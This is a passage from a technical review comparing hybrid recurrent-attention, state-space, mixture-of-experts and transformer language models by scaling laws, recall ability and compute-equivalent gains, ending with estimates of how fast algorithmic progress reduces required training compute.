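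The 1.54 figure also depends on keeping the model at 7 billion parameters. Olmo 3 had already seen almost 900 tokens per parameter, so extra text improved it very little, and matching the hybrid with text alone takes a lot of compute. According to the team's scaling law for transformers, a 54% increase in tokens lowers the loss about as much as making the model one-sixth larger. A developer free to choose the model's size could therefore match that lead with a transformer using perhaps 1.2 times the compute. On a broader mix of text, where the hybrid's final lead was about 0.03, the transformer would have to be more than a third larger.

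### Fitting the curves on small models

Merrill and colleagues also ran a smaller controlled study of a transformer, a pure gated DeltaNet model and a hybrid. They trained each architecture at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, and measured each size at five data budgets from 10 to 160 tokens per parameter. They covered all five budgets in a single run per model by lowering the learning rate to zero at each budget, recording the loss, and then continuing. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to the resulting 35 losses for each architecture.

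With all the constants free, they could not tell the exponents apart. For the transformer α was 0.252 and β was 0.213, and for the hybrid they were 0.226 and 0.219. The hybrid's 95% interval for α alone runs from 0.15 to 0.27. The fits project these losses for models with the best balance of size and text:

| Compute (FLOP) | Transformer | Hybrid | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
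| 10¹⁸ | 3.57 | 3.46 | −0.19 to −0.05 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.78 | 2.71 | −0.10 to −0.04 |
| 10²¹ | 2.51 | 2.46 | −0.11 to +0.01 |
| 10²² | 2.31 | 2.27 | −0.14 to +0.06 |
| 10²³ | 2.15 | 2.12 | −0.17 to +0.11 |

The central estimates imply a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.7 from 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP and about 1.9 at 10²³, which looks much more like an offset than a change of slope. But from 10²¹ FLOP upwards the intervals include zero, so the fits alone can't rule out that the transformer is better at large scale. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the team calculated the intervals as if the 35 results were independent, when they come from only seven runs.

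To compare the architectures more precisely, the team set both exponents to 0.22 for every architecture and refitted the other constants. The data coefficient B was then 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the intervals did not overlap. Because the exponent is so small, the transformer would need almost 1.8 times as many tokens to offset this 12% difference and bring its data term, B/D^β, down to the hybrid's level.

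But the data term is only part of the loss, and the same fit gives the hybrid a slightly higher irreducible loss, E, of 1.58 against 1.55. At 7 billion parameters and 6 trillion tokens, this cancels the hybrid's advantage, and the formulas predict a loss of about 2.15 for both models. Since the real hybrid's loss was 0.03 lower, the predicted tie probably comes from an error in E, which can't be estimated precisely from small models. The fit with free exponents reverses the order, with an E of about 1.64 for the transformer and 1.60 for the hybrid. So the lower B is good evidence that the hybrid learns more from each token, but it isn't a reliable measure of how much compute the hybrid saves.

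The study also projects that the hybrid's token saving grows with model size, from 1.3-fold at 1 billion parameters to 1.9-fold at 70 billion. All the projections are for the same loss, 2.474, which a larger model reaches with less text, so they don't show that the saving grows with compute. The 70-billion-parameter transformer reaches that loss after only 9 billion tokens, about one for every eight parameters, and no developer would train a model that way. The total compute is a few times 10²¹ FLOP or less in every case. The intervals around the projected savings are also wide. The interval for the 70-billion-parameter model runs from 0.7 to 5.8, and only the 3-billion-parameter model, of the six sizes projected, has an interval entirely above 1.

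The fitted laws predicted the final loss of Olmo 3 7B, which used about 250 times the compute of the study's largest run, to within 0.28%, and were equally accurate for Olmo Hybrid. For Olmo 3 32B, at about 1,100 times the compute, the error was 1.69%. An error of 0.28% is about 0.006 in loss, well below the hybrid's lead of 0.03, but 1.69% is 0.034, about as large as the lead. At that scale, the fits could show which architecture is better only if their errors for the two were similar.

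Merrill and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect an offset. They treat language as many small tasks, which a model learns from the most common to the rarest. The scaling exponent then depends only on how quickly the tasks become rarer, which is a property of the text. An architecture that can represent more of the tasks compactly needs fewer parameters and examples to learn them, so it has lower coefficients but the same exponent. One of their experiments doesn't fit this explanation well, because Gated DeltaNet without the sign change should be less expressive but scaled about equally well. Something else, such as more stable training, may account for part of the gain.

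### The choice of recurrent layer

A hybrid's advantage depends heavily on which recurrent layer it uses. The same study tested Mamba-2, a widely used state-space layer whose memory fades but has no step for erasing a particular address. These are the losses on answers to mathematics, programming and general questions, in bits per byte:

| Architecture | 60M | 190M | 370M | 760M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
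| Transformer | 1.155 | 0.950 | 0.839 | 0.747 | 0.682 |
| Pure Mamba-2 | 1.146 | 0.941 | 0.843 | 0.750 | 0.718 |
| Pure gated DeltaNet | 1.080 | 0.895 | 0.795 | 0.722 | 0.677 |
| Mamba-2 hybrid | 1.130 | 0.921 | 0.828 | 0.732 | 0.698 |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid | 1.077 | 0.891 | 0.799 | 0.717 | 0.669 |

The Mamba-2 hybrid beat the transformer at every size up to 760 million parameters but lost to it at 1 billion, so the results at smaller sizes did not predict which design would do better at 1 billion.

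The gated DeltaNet hybrid stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 0.078 to 0.013. The sizes in the table are nominal (the "760M" hybrid has 948 million parameters), and the transformer's improvement between the last two sizes is suspiciously large. Still, these results don't support the idea that the hybrid's gain grows with scale.

Mongaras and Larson (2026), in *2Mamba2Furious*, also found that Mamba-2 had a higher loss than full attention, though it did much better than older forms of linear attention. They trained models with a Llama 2 design and about 300 million parameters on texts of up to 2,048 tokens, changing only the attention mechanism. Giving Mamba-2 a larger memory nearly closed the gap with full attention, which suggests that memory size accounted for much of the difference.

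The exact proportion of attention layers seems to matter less. At 1 billion parameters, Olmo hybrids with 50%, 25% and 12.5% attention scored 0.674, 0.669 and 0.675, all better than the transformer's 0.682 (lower is better). Kimi K3 uses 26% attention, almost the same proportion as Olmo Hybrid. Cooper and colleagues prove that no order of layers is best for every task, since each order beats all others of the same depth and memory on at least one task.

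### Other estimates of the gain

Poli, Thomas and colleagues had already arrived at 25% attention in *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (2024). They trained more than 500 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including hybrids of attention with Mamba or with Hyena, a layer based on long convolutions. At equal compute, their hybrids had up to 20% lower perplexity than the best earlier designs.

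This result looks different from the others because it is given in perplexity. A 20% reduction in perplexity is a drop of 0.22 in loss, and the Olmo transformer would need about four times the compute to get the same drop, starting from 10¹⁹ FLOP. The comparison is loose because the two teams used different text, and 20% was the largest improvement in the study. The ranking of designs also depended on whether the models processed text as word pieces or single bytes. With single bytes, transformers did much worse than all the alternatives, including models with no attention.

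The largest study of a purely recurrent design is *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025), which compared 380 runs of xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM, with 292 runs of a Llama-style transformer. The models had 80 million to 7 billion parameters and trained on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. At every level of compute, over almost five orders of magnitude, the best xLSTM had a lower loss than the best transformer. The study measured only loss, so it doesn't show whether the lead carries over to benchmarks.

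The exponents for how fast loss fell with compute were again almost equal. They were 0.050 for transformers and 0.047 for xLSTM at 22 training tokens per parameter, and 0.049 and 0.047 at 550. The transformer's exponent was slightly larger at all five ratios the team compared. If the difference at 22 tokens per parameter is real, xLSTM's compute-equivalent gain shrinks by about 14% with every tenfold increase in compute. However, the fits have no term for irreducible loss, and leaving it out could easily produce such a small difference.

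xLSTM seems to save compute in a different way from Olmo Hybrid. At the best balance of size and text, transformers and xLSTM models with the same number of parameters had almost the same loss. But xLSTM uses fewer operations per token, so the same budget pays for a larger model. Olmo Hybrid gets its gain mostly by learning more from each token. 6ND captures a saving in tokens, but it would miss much of xLSTM's gain, because it assigns the same cost per token to any two models of equal size. Beck and colleagues therefore counted every operation in full.

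*Kimi Linear*, from Moonshot AI, gives the smallest estimate, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.16. This means the hybrid needed about 14% less compute to match an attention-only model in scaling experiments. In a separate comparison, with both models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the hybrid scored 51.0 on MMLU-Pro, higher than the attention-only model. The estimated gain may be small partly because the baseline was stronger. All the models were mixtures of experts, and the baseline used a newer, compressed form of attention from DeepSeek.

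Larger gains reported for new models usually come from several changes at once. Moonshot AI advertises a 2.5-fold improvement in scaling efficiency for Kimi K3 over Kimi K2. The gain reflects sparser experts, new connections between layers, and better data and training methods, as well as the recurrent layers. If the hybrid design contributed about as much as it did in Kimi Linear, most of the gain came from the other changes.

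Differences of this size are hard to see when comparing models from different developers. Kimi Linear took about 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP to train and scored 68.5 on a set of mathematics tests. Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3 each took 2.6 times as much compute and scored 55.1 and 54.6, so switching from Olmo 3's architecture to the hybrid added half a point. Kimi Linear and Olmo Hybrid are both three-quarters recurrent, so other differences between them must account for most of the 13-point gap in their scores.

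### How context length changes the answer

All these gains depend on the length of the training texts, because attention takes up more of the compute as texts get longer. The rule of thumb from the start, n/(12d), gives the extra compute that full attention adds to 6ND for a context of n tokens and a model of width d:

| Context length (tokens) | Width 1,024 (a few hundred million parameters) | Width 4,096 (about 7 billion parameters) |
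|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 17% | 4% |
| 8,192 | 67% | 17% |
| 16,384 | 133% | 33% |
| 131,072 | 1,067% | 267% |

A hybrid that uses attention in a quarter of its layers avoids about three-quarters of this compute. For the wider model, that reduces the compute per token by a factor of about 1.1 at a length of 8,192 tokens and 2.2 at 131,072. This saving is separate from any improvement in how much the model learns per token. Little of it appears in the comparison with Olmo 3, because Olmo 3's sliding windows already avoid most of the extra compute that long texts require.

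The table also shows why small experiments can exaggerate the benefit of removing attention. At 8,192 tokens, the context Beck and colleagues used for most of their runs, attention increases the narrow model's compute by 67% but the wide model's by only 17%. If xLSTM's advantage comes mainly from using less compute per token, it should shrink as models get wider, unless contexts grow as well. That would fit the transformer's slightly larger exponents.

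Beck and colleagues repeated part of their study with contexts of 2,048 and 16,384 tokens. As the context grew, the best transformer for a fixed compute budget became much smaller and trained on less text, because attention used more of the budget. The best xLSTM stayed about the same size and trained on slightly more text. xLSTM had the lower loss at all three lengths, and its lead was largest at 16,384.

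For most existing models, the effect on total pretraining compute is small, because developers train mostly on fairly short texts and extend the context only at the end. At inference, however, the largest xLSTM in the study produced each new token faster than the smallest transformer when given a 16,000-token prompt. This speed gives developers a good reason to adopt recurrent layers even if they save only 14% in training.

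The comparison also depends on the length of the text in the test. After their contexts were extended by the same method, Olmo 3, a transformer, scored 95.8 and Olmo Hybrid 92.8 on the 4,000-token version of RULER, which tests finding and using information in long texts. On the 64,000-token version, Olmo Hybrid led by 76.9 to 70.9. A compute-equivalent gain would therefore favour the transformer if it were based on the short version and the hybrid if it were based on the long one.

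### Looped transformers

Looped transformers send each token through the same layers several times. This saves parameters but not operations, so 6ND underestimates their compute unless N is multiplied by the number of passes. Each pass also repeats the attention step, which takes a lot of compute on long texts. *LT2* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced most of the attention layers in a looped model with gated DeltaNet, and its average benchmark score rose from 59.3% to 61.4%.

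## Do two architectures with the same loss have the same abilities?

A compute-equivalent gain measured in loss carries over to capability only if models with equal loss have equal abilities. Transformers and state-space models trained on the same text with equal loss are roughly equally good at short questions that they answer from general knowledge. But purely recurrent models are much worse at finding details in a long text than their loss suggests, and mixture-of-experts models are better at remembering facts than theirs suggests.

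If a new architecture reaches the old one's loss with half the compute but is worse at some task, it needs extra training to catch up on that task. Its compute gain for the task is therefore less than 2 and may be below 1.

### Loss on one text against loss on another

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested the assumption on more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They studied loss-to-loss laws, which relate a model's loss on one set of text to its loss on another:

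L_y ≈ K·(L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y.

Here L_x might be the loss on web pages and L_y the loss on the correct answers to a benchmark's questions. E_x and E_y are the irreducible losses on the two sets, and K and κ are fitted constants. If κ is 1.2, for example, halving the reducible loss on web pages cuts the reducible loss on the answers by 56%. Training a model with more compute lowers both losses along the curve.

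The team changed one feature of a model at a time and retrained it from scratch. If the new checkpoints fell on the old curve, the change had not affected how loss on one text translates into loss on another. The team trained Llama-style transformers and Mamba state-space models, mostly with about 420 million parameters, and added published models for comparison.

Changing the training text moved the curve a long way. The tokenizer usually made a small difference, and model size, context length and learning rate made almost none. The Llama and Mamba curves nearly coincided when the models shared a tokenizer and training text. The table compares three pairs of models after about 8 billion tokens, with the Mamba model's loss first in each cell:

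| Training text | Loss on that text | MMLU answers | ARC-Easy answers | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 / 2.90 | 2.14 / 2.24 | 5.27 / 5.73 | 3.88 / 4.04 |
| The Pile, uncopyrighted part | 2.75 / 2.75 | 4.51 / 4.46 | 6.07 / 5.96 | 4.70 / 4.68 |
| C4 | 3.17 / 3.17 | 5.04 / 5.33 | 6.34 / 6.25 | 4.75 / 4.78 |

The training text affects the average far more than the architecture does. The Llama model trained on FineWeb-Edu and the one trained on the Pile have almost the same loss (3.74 and 3.77) on RefinedWeb, another collection of web pages, but their losses on MMLU answers are 2.24 and 4.46.

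The two architectures match less closely on individual tests. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the Mamba model trained on FineWeb-Edu has a loss 0.46 lower than its Llama partner's. That gap is nearly as large as the effect of training the Llama model on C4 instead. A smaller pair trained on FineWeb-Edu differs by 0.36 in the same direction, so the gap probably isn't due to chance alone.

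In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) call the general pattern the "perplexity-capability correspondence" and rely on it to infer abilities from loss. The evidence is narrower than that name suggests. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the loss on right answers, but a benchmark score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong ones. One of their Mamba models followed its curve on ARC-Challenge without ever beating chance. They tested no mixture-of-experts models, and none of their tests required a model to find something in a long text.

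The small scale of Mayilvahanan and colleagues' experiments may also have hidden differences between architectures. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports that most differences between carefully tuned architectures don't show up on standard benchmarks at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. Mayilvahanan and colleagues gave their models far less training than that. In Allen-Zhu's runs, the differences became measurable at 1 to 2 trillion tokens.

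### Why a fixed-size memory limits recall

If a recurrent model's fixed-size memory has b bits, it has at most 2^b possible states. Two texts that leave it in the same state lead to the same output, so the model can copy at most one of them correctly. With a vocabulary of D tokens, there are D^L possible texts of length L. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, conclude that for random texts

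copying error ≥ 1 − 2^b / D^L.

Copying more than half of such texts correctly therefore takes about L·log₂ D bits of memory, an amount that grows in proportion to the length of the text.

A transformer avoids this limit because it keeps a separate record of every earlier token. To copy a text, it can find where the last few tokens occurred before and output the token that came next. The paper proves that a two-layer transformer can do this for random texts, with a width that grows only as the logarithm of their length.

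The team then compared two published model families, Pythia transformers and Mamba models, which share a tokenizer and training text. The Mamba models had slightly lower perplexity at a given size, so a loss-based estimate would rank them higher. But the smallest Pythia model (410 million parameters) beat the largest Mamba model (2.8 billion) at finding a person's number in a phone book included in the prompt when the book had 70 or more entries.

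### Mamba-2 and transformers at 8 billion parameters

The best-known large comparison is by Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*. At Nvidia, they trained a transformer and a Mamba-2 model of about 8 billion parameters on the same text, once with 1.1 trillion tokens and once with 3.5 trillion. They also trained a hybrid on the larger amount. These are the percentages of correct answers:

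| Model | Training tokens | Five common-sense and science tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.1 trillion | 67.9 | 46.3 |
| Mamba-2 | 1.1 trillion | 68.6 | 29.2 |
| Transformer | 3.5 trillion | 68.1 | 50.1 |
| Mamba-2 | 3.5 trillion | 70.6 | 48.7 |
| Hybrid | 3.5 trillion | 70.7 | 53.6 |

The 17-point gap on MMLU after 1.1 trillion tokens came from the question format. When the researchers left out the lettered list of answers, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did, Mamba-2 scored 38.2 and the transformer 39.2. The two models had apparently learned about the same amount, but Mamba-2 had not yet learned to match an answer with its letter. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also left out the list, and their results agree with this study's results for that format.

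The models are similar in size, so the number of tokens can stand in for compute. Mamba-2 needed between 1.1 and 3.5 trillion tokens to match the transformer's MMLU score after 1.1 trillion, so its compute-equivalent gain on that test is between 0.3 and 1. On the other five tests, Mamba-2 scored higher after 1.1 trillion tokens than the transformer did after 3.5 trillion, which implies a gain of more than 3. The second figure is unreliable because the transformer improved by only 0.3 points with the extra text, and the longer runs used different training settings. Even so, no single gain describes both results.

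Longer training improved Mamba-2's recall but did not fix it. The transformer found phone numbers almost perfectly in phone books of up to 4,096 tokens, the length of its training texts. Mamba-2 began to fail beyond about 500 tokens after the shorter training run and about 1,000 after the longer one. Its wrong answers often had several correct digits in the right places.

A shortage of bits can't be the reason, because with the paper's settings each Mamba-2 layer stores about a million numbers. At 16 bits each, those numbers could encode a random text of more than 900,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 256,000. But like Olmo Hybrid's recurrent layers, each Mamba-2 layer divides its memory into small matrices. With these settings, each matrix can hold only 128 keys without overlap.

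In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) found another cause. They gave the same Nvidia model the name to look up before the phone book, so it needed to store only one number. Accuracy still fell as the book grew. Adding a word that marked the right entry more than doubled accuracy on long books.

Each Mamba layer has gates that control how strongly a token changes the memory, and it computes them from its current representation of that token. Without the marker, the representation took nearly ten layers to show clearly that an entry was the right one, and the gates responded several layers after that. By then the token had already passed many of the layers that needed to store it. When the researchers raised the gates by hand for the digits of the right number, the model's accuracy became nearly perfect, so a larger memory alone would not solve the problem.

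### What hybrids changed

Only four of the Nvidia hybrid's 56 layers were attention layers, but it looked up numbers perfectly in phone books of up to 5,500 tokens and beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests. It still had trouble with some questions that require information from several documents. After further training on texts of 32,000 tokens, it scored 41.9 on one version of HotpotQA, a test of such questions, while the transformer scored 48.2. On another version, with different irrelevant paragraphs added, the hybrid led 38.5 to 35.0.

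*A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) compares hybrids with different proportions of attention layers. Average performance on language-modelling tasks hardly changed with the proportion, but recall improved on RULER, the long-text benchmark. Recall scores were between 0.10 and 0.35 with no attention layers, and rose to around the transformer's 0.42 with one attention layer for every three recurrent layers, the proportion in Olmo Hybrid. Hybrids and transformers also differ in abilities other than recall, since Olmo Hybrid's gains over Olmo 3 varied a lot by subject.

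Purely recurrent models are still worse than transformers at recalling details from a text. Allen-Zhu trained transformers and three kinds of recurrent model with up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. Some of the recurrent models beat the transformers on the average of 13 standard benchmarks. But every recurrent model did worse than transformers of its size at recalling a birth year from a few short statements mixed with 500 unrelated tokens. The smaller recurrent models did worse despite having trained on longer texts than the transformers, which should have helped them.

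Another of Allen-Zhu's tests was too hard to separate the architectures. Given Ann's birth year and the statement that Bob was born in the same year as Ann, a model had to give Bob's birth year without writing out any steps. With three possible years, no model reliably beat guessing. The 8-billion-parameter transformers got about half right, but most of this advantage disappeared when the test included 500 unrelated tokens.

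### Extra experts and memorization

*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi et al., 2024) argues that the extra parameters of a mixture-of-experts model help with memorization more than with reasoning.

Part of the argument is a mathematical analysis of models with one layer. A dense model needs roughly n parameters to memorize arbitrary yes-or-no labels for n random texts, because the labels contain n bits. An MoE model can divide the texts among its experts and use only one expert for each text. It also needs about n parameters in total, but only about √(nm) active ones, where m is the model's width. For a million texts and a width of 100, that is 10,000 active parameters instead of a million, ignoring logarithmic factors.

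The reasoning problem is to decide whether a two-step path connects two points in a network. Attention has to gather information about both points before any expert can process it. A model too narrow to carry that information fails no matter how many experts it has, but a wider dense model can solve the problem.

Experiments on small models fitted this theory. The largest phone book a model could memorize during training depended on its total parameters. One MoE model with 42 million active parameters outperformed a dense model with ten times as many. When models had to find the shortest path through a network of 50 points, performance depended mainly on active parameters.

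The team also trained ordinary MoE and dense language models on about 63 billion tokens and compared them at equal perplexity. The MoE models were better at factual questions and about equal at common-sense reasoning and mathematics. Estimating an MoE model's abilities from dense models with the same loss would therefore underestimate its factual knowledge but be about right for its reasoning.

*Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) later found a disadvantage in reasoning as well. The team trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on 125 billion tokens. Adding experts always lowered the training loss, and it also raised scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. Scores on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, rose and then fell while the loss kept improving, and programming scores declined similarly.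 Among models with the same training loss, those that used more experts per token did better at mathematics. Reinforcement learning and taking the most common of 128 answers both raised the mathematics scores but did not remove the decline.

The two studies may have reached different results on mathematics because they measured loss differently. *Mixture of Parrots* used separate models for mathematics and measured their perplexity on mathematical text. Nakamura and colleagues trained on a broad mixture of data, where a model can lower its loss by memorizing facts that don't help with mathematics.

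The decline also depends on the amount of training text. Nakamura and colleagues kept the text fixed at 125 billion tokens, so adding experts left fewer tokens per parameter. Mathematics scores peaked at about 20 tokens per total parameter, which meant a model with roughly 6 billion total parameters. DeepSeek-V3 had about 22 tokens per total parameter, which is close to the best ratio if the same ratio holds for much larger models. Nakamura's team expects more training text to favour sparser models, even for reasoning.

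### Changes within a transformer

Some changes to a transformer affect abilities much more than loss. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on the same 23 billion tokens, changing one or two components at a time. In standard attention, the weights on earlier tokens add up to 1, so more weight on one token means less on the others. Sigmoid attention sets each weight independently. Switching to it raised the loss by only 2.4%, roughly the effect of cutting compute by a third, according to the refitted Chinchilla formula. But the average score on 12 benchmarks fell from 48.3 to 32.2. On LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage, the score fell from 42 to nearly zero.

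The 16-point drop in the average may be an error, because the paper's description of the separate tasks implies a drop of 11 points at most. The mismatch between loss and benchmark scores also appeared only with changes to how attention combines tokens. A change to the connections between layers raised the loss by 13%, and benchmark scores fell about as much as expected from that loss.

Other differences are smaller. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026), a wide model with 64 layers reached a clearly lower training loss than a narrow one with 256 layers but scored slightly worse on benchmarks. *Nexus* (2026) reports better benchmark scores at nearly the same loss from changing only the optimizer. So Mayilvahanan and colleagues' finding that model shape and training settings don't matter may hold only for the ordinary range of settings they tried.

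### Which abilities loss misjudges

These findings conflict less than they appear to, because average loss can hide a large weakness in one ability. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 1% of tokens require exact recall of something far back in the text, and that a recurrent model's loss on those tokens is 2 higher than a transformer's. This adds only 0.02 to its average loss. If the recurrent model's loss is 0.02 lower on the other tokens, the two models have the same average loss and will probably do about equally well on most short tests, but only the transformer can reliably find a phone number in a long list.

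A purely recurrent model will do worse than its loss predicts on tasks that depend on details in the prompt, such as copying text, answering questions about a document or learning a format from examples. Adding attention to a quarter of the layers removes most of this shortfall, though the model may still do worse than predicted on questions about several documents.

For an MoE model, the estimate will usually be too low for factual knowledge. It may be too high for mathematics and programming if the model has many experts and relatively little training text, but the evidence for this comes from much smaller models than those now in use. Abnar and colleagues found that sparser models were worse at reading comprehension than denser ones with the same loss, which suggests that the estimate may be too high for more than mathematics and programming.

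## How fast does the compute needed for a given capability fall?

The training compute needed to reach a given loss has fallen about threefold a year, and the compute needed for a given benchmark performance has probably fallen faster. Estimates run from about 2 to 60 times a year. Researchers call this fall "algorithmic progress", but the term also covers better training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) calls it "a bit of a misnomer".

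### Why the rate is hard to measure

The best models have used more compute and better methods almost every year, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. In an invented example, the best model of 2020 used 10²² FLOP, the best model of 2023 used 10²⁴, and the newer one scores 24 points higher on a capability index. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 12 points, compute accounts for the whole gain and methods did not improve. If each adds only 8 points, compute accounts for 16 points. The other 8 points equal the gain from another tenfold increase in compute, so methods improved by a factor of ten in three years, or about 2.2 per year.

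Any estimate of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls depends on how much more compute improved capability at a fixed date. Researchers can't determine that from two models from different years, but they can estimate it by fitting a formula to many models of different sizes and dates, comparing models within one family, or retraining old recipes alongside new ones.

### The first large estimate

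Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, fitted a formula to 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. The models' compute covered more than eight orders of magnitude. The team measured capability as loss on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. They started from the Chinchilla formula and let parameters and training tokens become more effective every year:

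L = E + A/(N·e^(g_N·t))^α + B/(D·e^(g_D·t))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g_N and g_D are the yearly growth rates of effective parameters and effective data. A model with N parameters in year t performs like a model with N·e^(g_N·t) parameters at the reference date. Because compute is about 6ND, effective compute grows at the rate g_N + g_D. For example, if effective parameters and effective data each doubled every 16.8 months, effective compute would double every 8.4 months.

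The team's preferred estimate is that better methods double effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute required falls 2.7-fold per year (interval about 1.8 to 5.3). Growth in compute still contributed more to the fall in loss than better methods did.

The team compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. The preferred version explained about 91% of the variation in the held-out results. Versions in which the scaling exponents differed or changed over time did nearly as well, at 88 to 91%. So we can't tell from these results whether progress reduced the compute needed by the same factor at every scale or by a factor that varied with scale. The distinction affects the estimated yearly rate because models also grew over the period. If a new method helps large models more than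 small ones, as the transformer did when it replaced the LSTM, fitting the formula can attribute part of the effect of scale to time.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill pointed out another problem, a selection bias that could inflate the estimate. Developers chose their compute budgets partly according to how good their methods were, but the dataset records only a method's date, not its quality. If the small models in the data tend to use unusually efficient methods, their losses will be lower than their compute alone would give. The formula then underestimates how much compute reduces loss, and so converts each year's improvement into too large a multiple of compute. This pattern is plausible for published research, because researchers seldom write a paper about a small model with a poor loss. But if developers gave the largest budgets to the best methods, the bias would make progress look too slow.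 In either case, collecting more models of the same kind wouldn't remove the bias.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two other estimates of nearly the same size. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, halving the compute required every six months. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated a threefold yearly improvement, or a halving every seven and a half months, from the falling prices of open models after adjusting for cheaper hardware. The agreement provides less support than it seems to, because Amodei was guessing and prices depend more on the compute needed to run a model than to train it.

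### Estimates from a capability index

Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, later led the work on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the study behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its capability scores come from benchmark results alone, so researchers can compare them with dates and compute afterwards. To estimate algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues wrote each model's capability as

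capability = k·ln C + b,

where k is the value of compute and b is the quality of the methods. An old and a new model are equally capable when k·ln C_old + b_old = k·ln C_new + b_new, which rearranges to

C_old / C_new = e^((b_new − b_old)/k).

The team took k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the recipe changes little within a family. The central value of k is 0.168, and b rises by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168) = e^1.77, or about 6.

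This figure is very sensitive to k, which affects it twice. A larger k means that compute explains more of each year's gain, so less is left for better methods. It also makes whatever is left worth a smaller multiple of compute. The best models' capability rose by 0.55 a year on the paper's scale. If their compute grew 4.5-fold a year, the calculation gives these results for three values of k:

| k | Yearly gain from compute | Yearly gain from methods | Yearly fall in required compute |
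|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 54-fold |
| 0.168 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 5.9-fold |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.4-fold |

The middle row reproduces the team's estimate. The other two rows use invented values of k, but the estimate varies about as much with values from real model families. It ranges from a factor of roughly 1 to 50 per year, depending on which Llama family is used to set k.

Epoch AI's more recent index scores show similar differences. From the smallest to the largest model in each family, scores rise by about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute for the first LLaMA models, about 15 for Llama 2, and about 8 for Llama 3.1. A k of 0.168 corresponds to about 9 points. Part of the variation is measurement error. For example, the 90% interval for LLaMA-7B is 18 points wide, which is more than the gain from the smallest to the largest model in its family.

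With these slopes, two well-known models give a rough estimate. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133 in December 2024 with 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a sixth as much. The 7 extra points correspond to another factor of 3 to 7 in compute, depending on the slope. Together, these factors imply that the compute needed for a given score fell 18- to 47-fold in 21 months, or 5- to 9-fold a year. Uncertainty about GPT-4's compute widens the annual range to 3- to 13-fold.

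DeepSeek-R1 followed less than a month after DeepSeek-V3 and scored almost 140. DeepSeek built it by applying further reinforcement learning to the same base model, so both models used the same pretraining compute. The formula would still count the extra 7 points as a several-fold fall in required compute. Index-based estimates that include reasoning models therefore combine gains from more efficient pretraining with gains from new kinds of post-training. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

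Epoch AI doesn't currently rely on one central estimate. *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, "possibly even ten times or more".

### Estimates of 2 and 60 times a year

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, gives a much higher estimate. For each of several capability levels, it identifies the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model had, then fits a line to the logarithm of their compute against date. The slope of the line is the rate at which the compute needed for that level falls. The capability scores come from the testing company Artificial Analysis and the compute estimates from Epoch AI. A weighted average of the slopes shows required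 compute falling by 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, which means it halves about every two months.

The weights are subjective, and the method is likely to give a high estimate because it measures how quickly developers catch up with an existing capability. Developers who come later have advantages that don't appear in their own compute. They can train on text written by a larger model, whose training compute the estimate leaves out. Recent models also get reasoning training, and their developers may have prepared them more closely for the benchmarks. The estimate may be about right for how soon a model trained with less compute will match today's best one, but it doesn't measure pretraining efficiency.

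Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, avoided the selection problem by running an experiment. They took one published model recipe and one public text collection from each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models using combinations of the two, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Because they chose the compute themselves, the amount could not depend on the quality of the method. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because models trained on different text are hard to compare by loss.

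Over the six years, better data cut the compute required 12-fold and better models cut it 3.7-fold. The two effects were mostly independent, so they multiply to a reduction of about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, required compute halves every 13 months, which is slower than the observational estimates.

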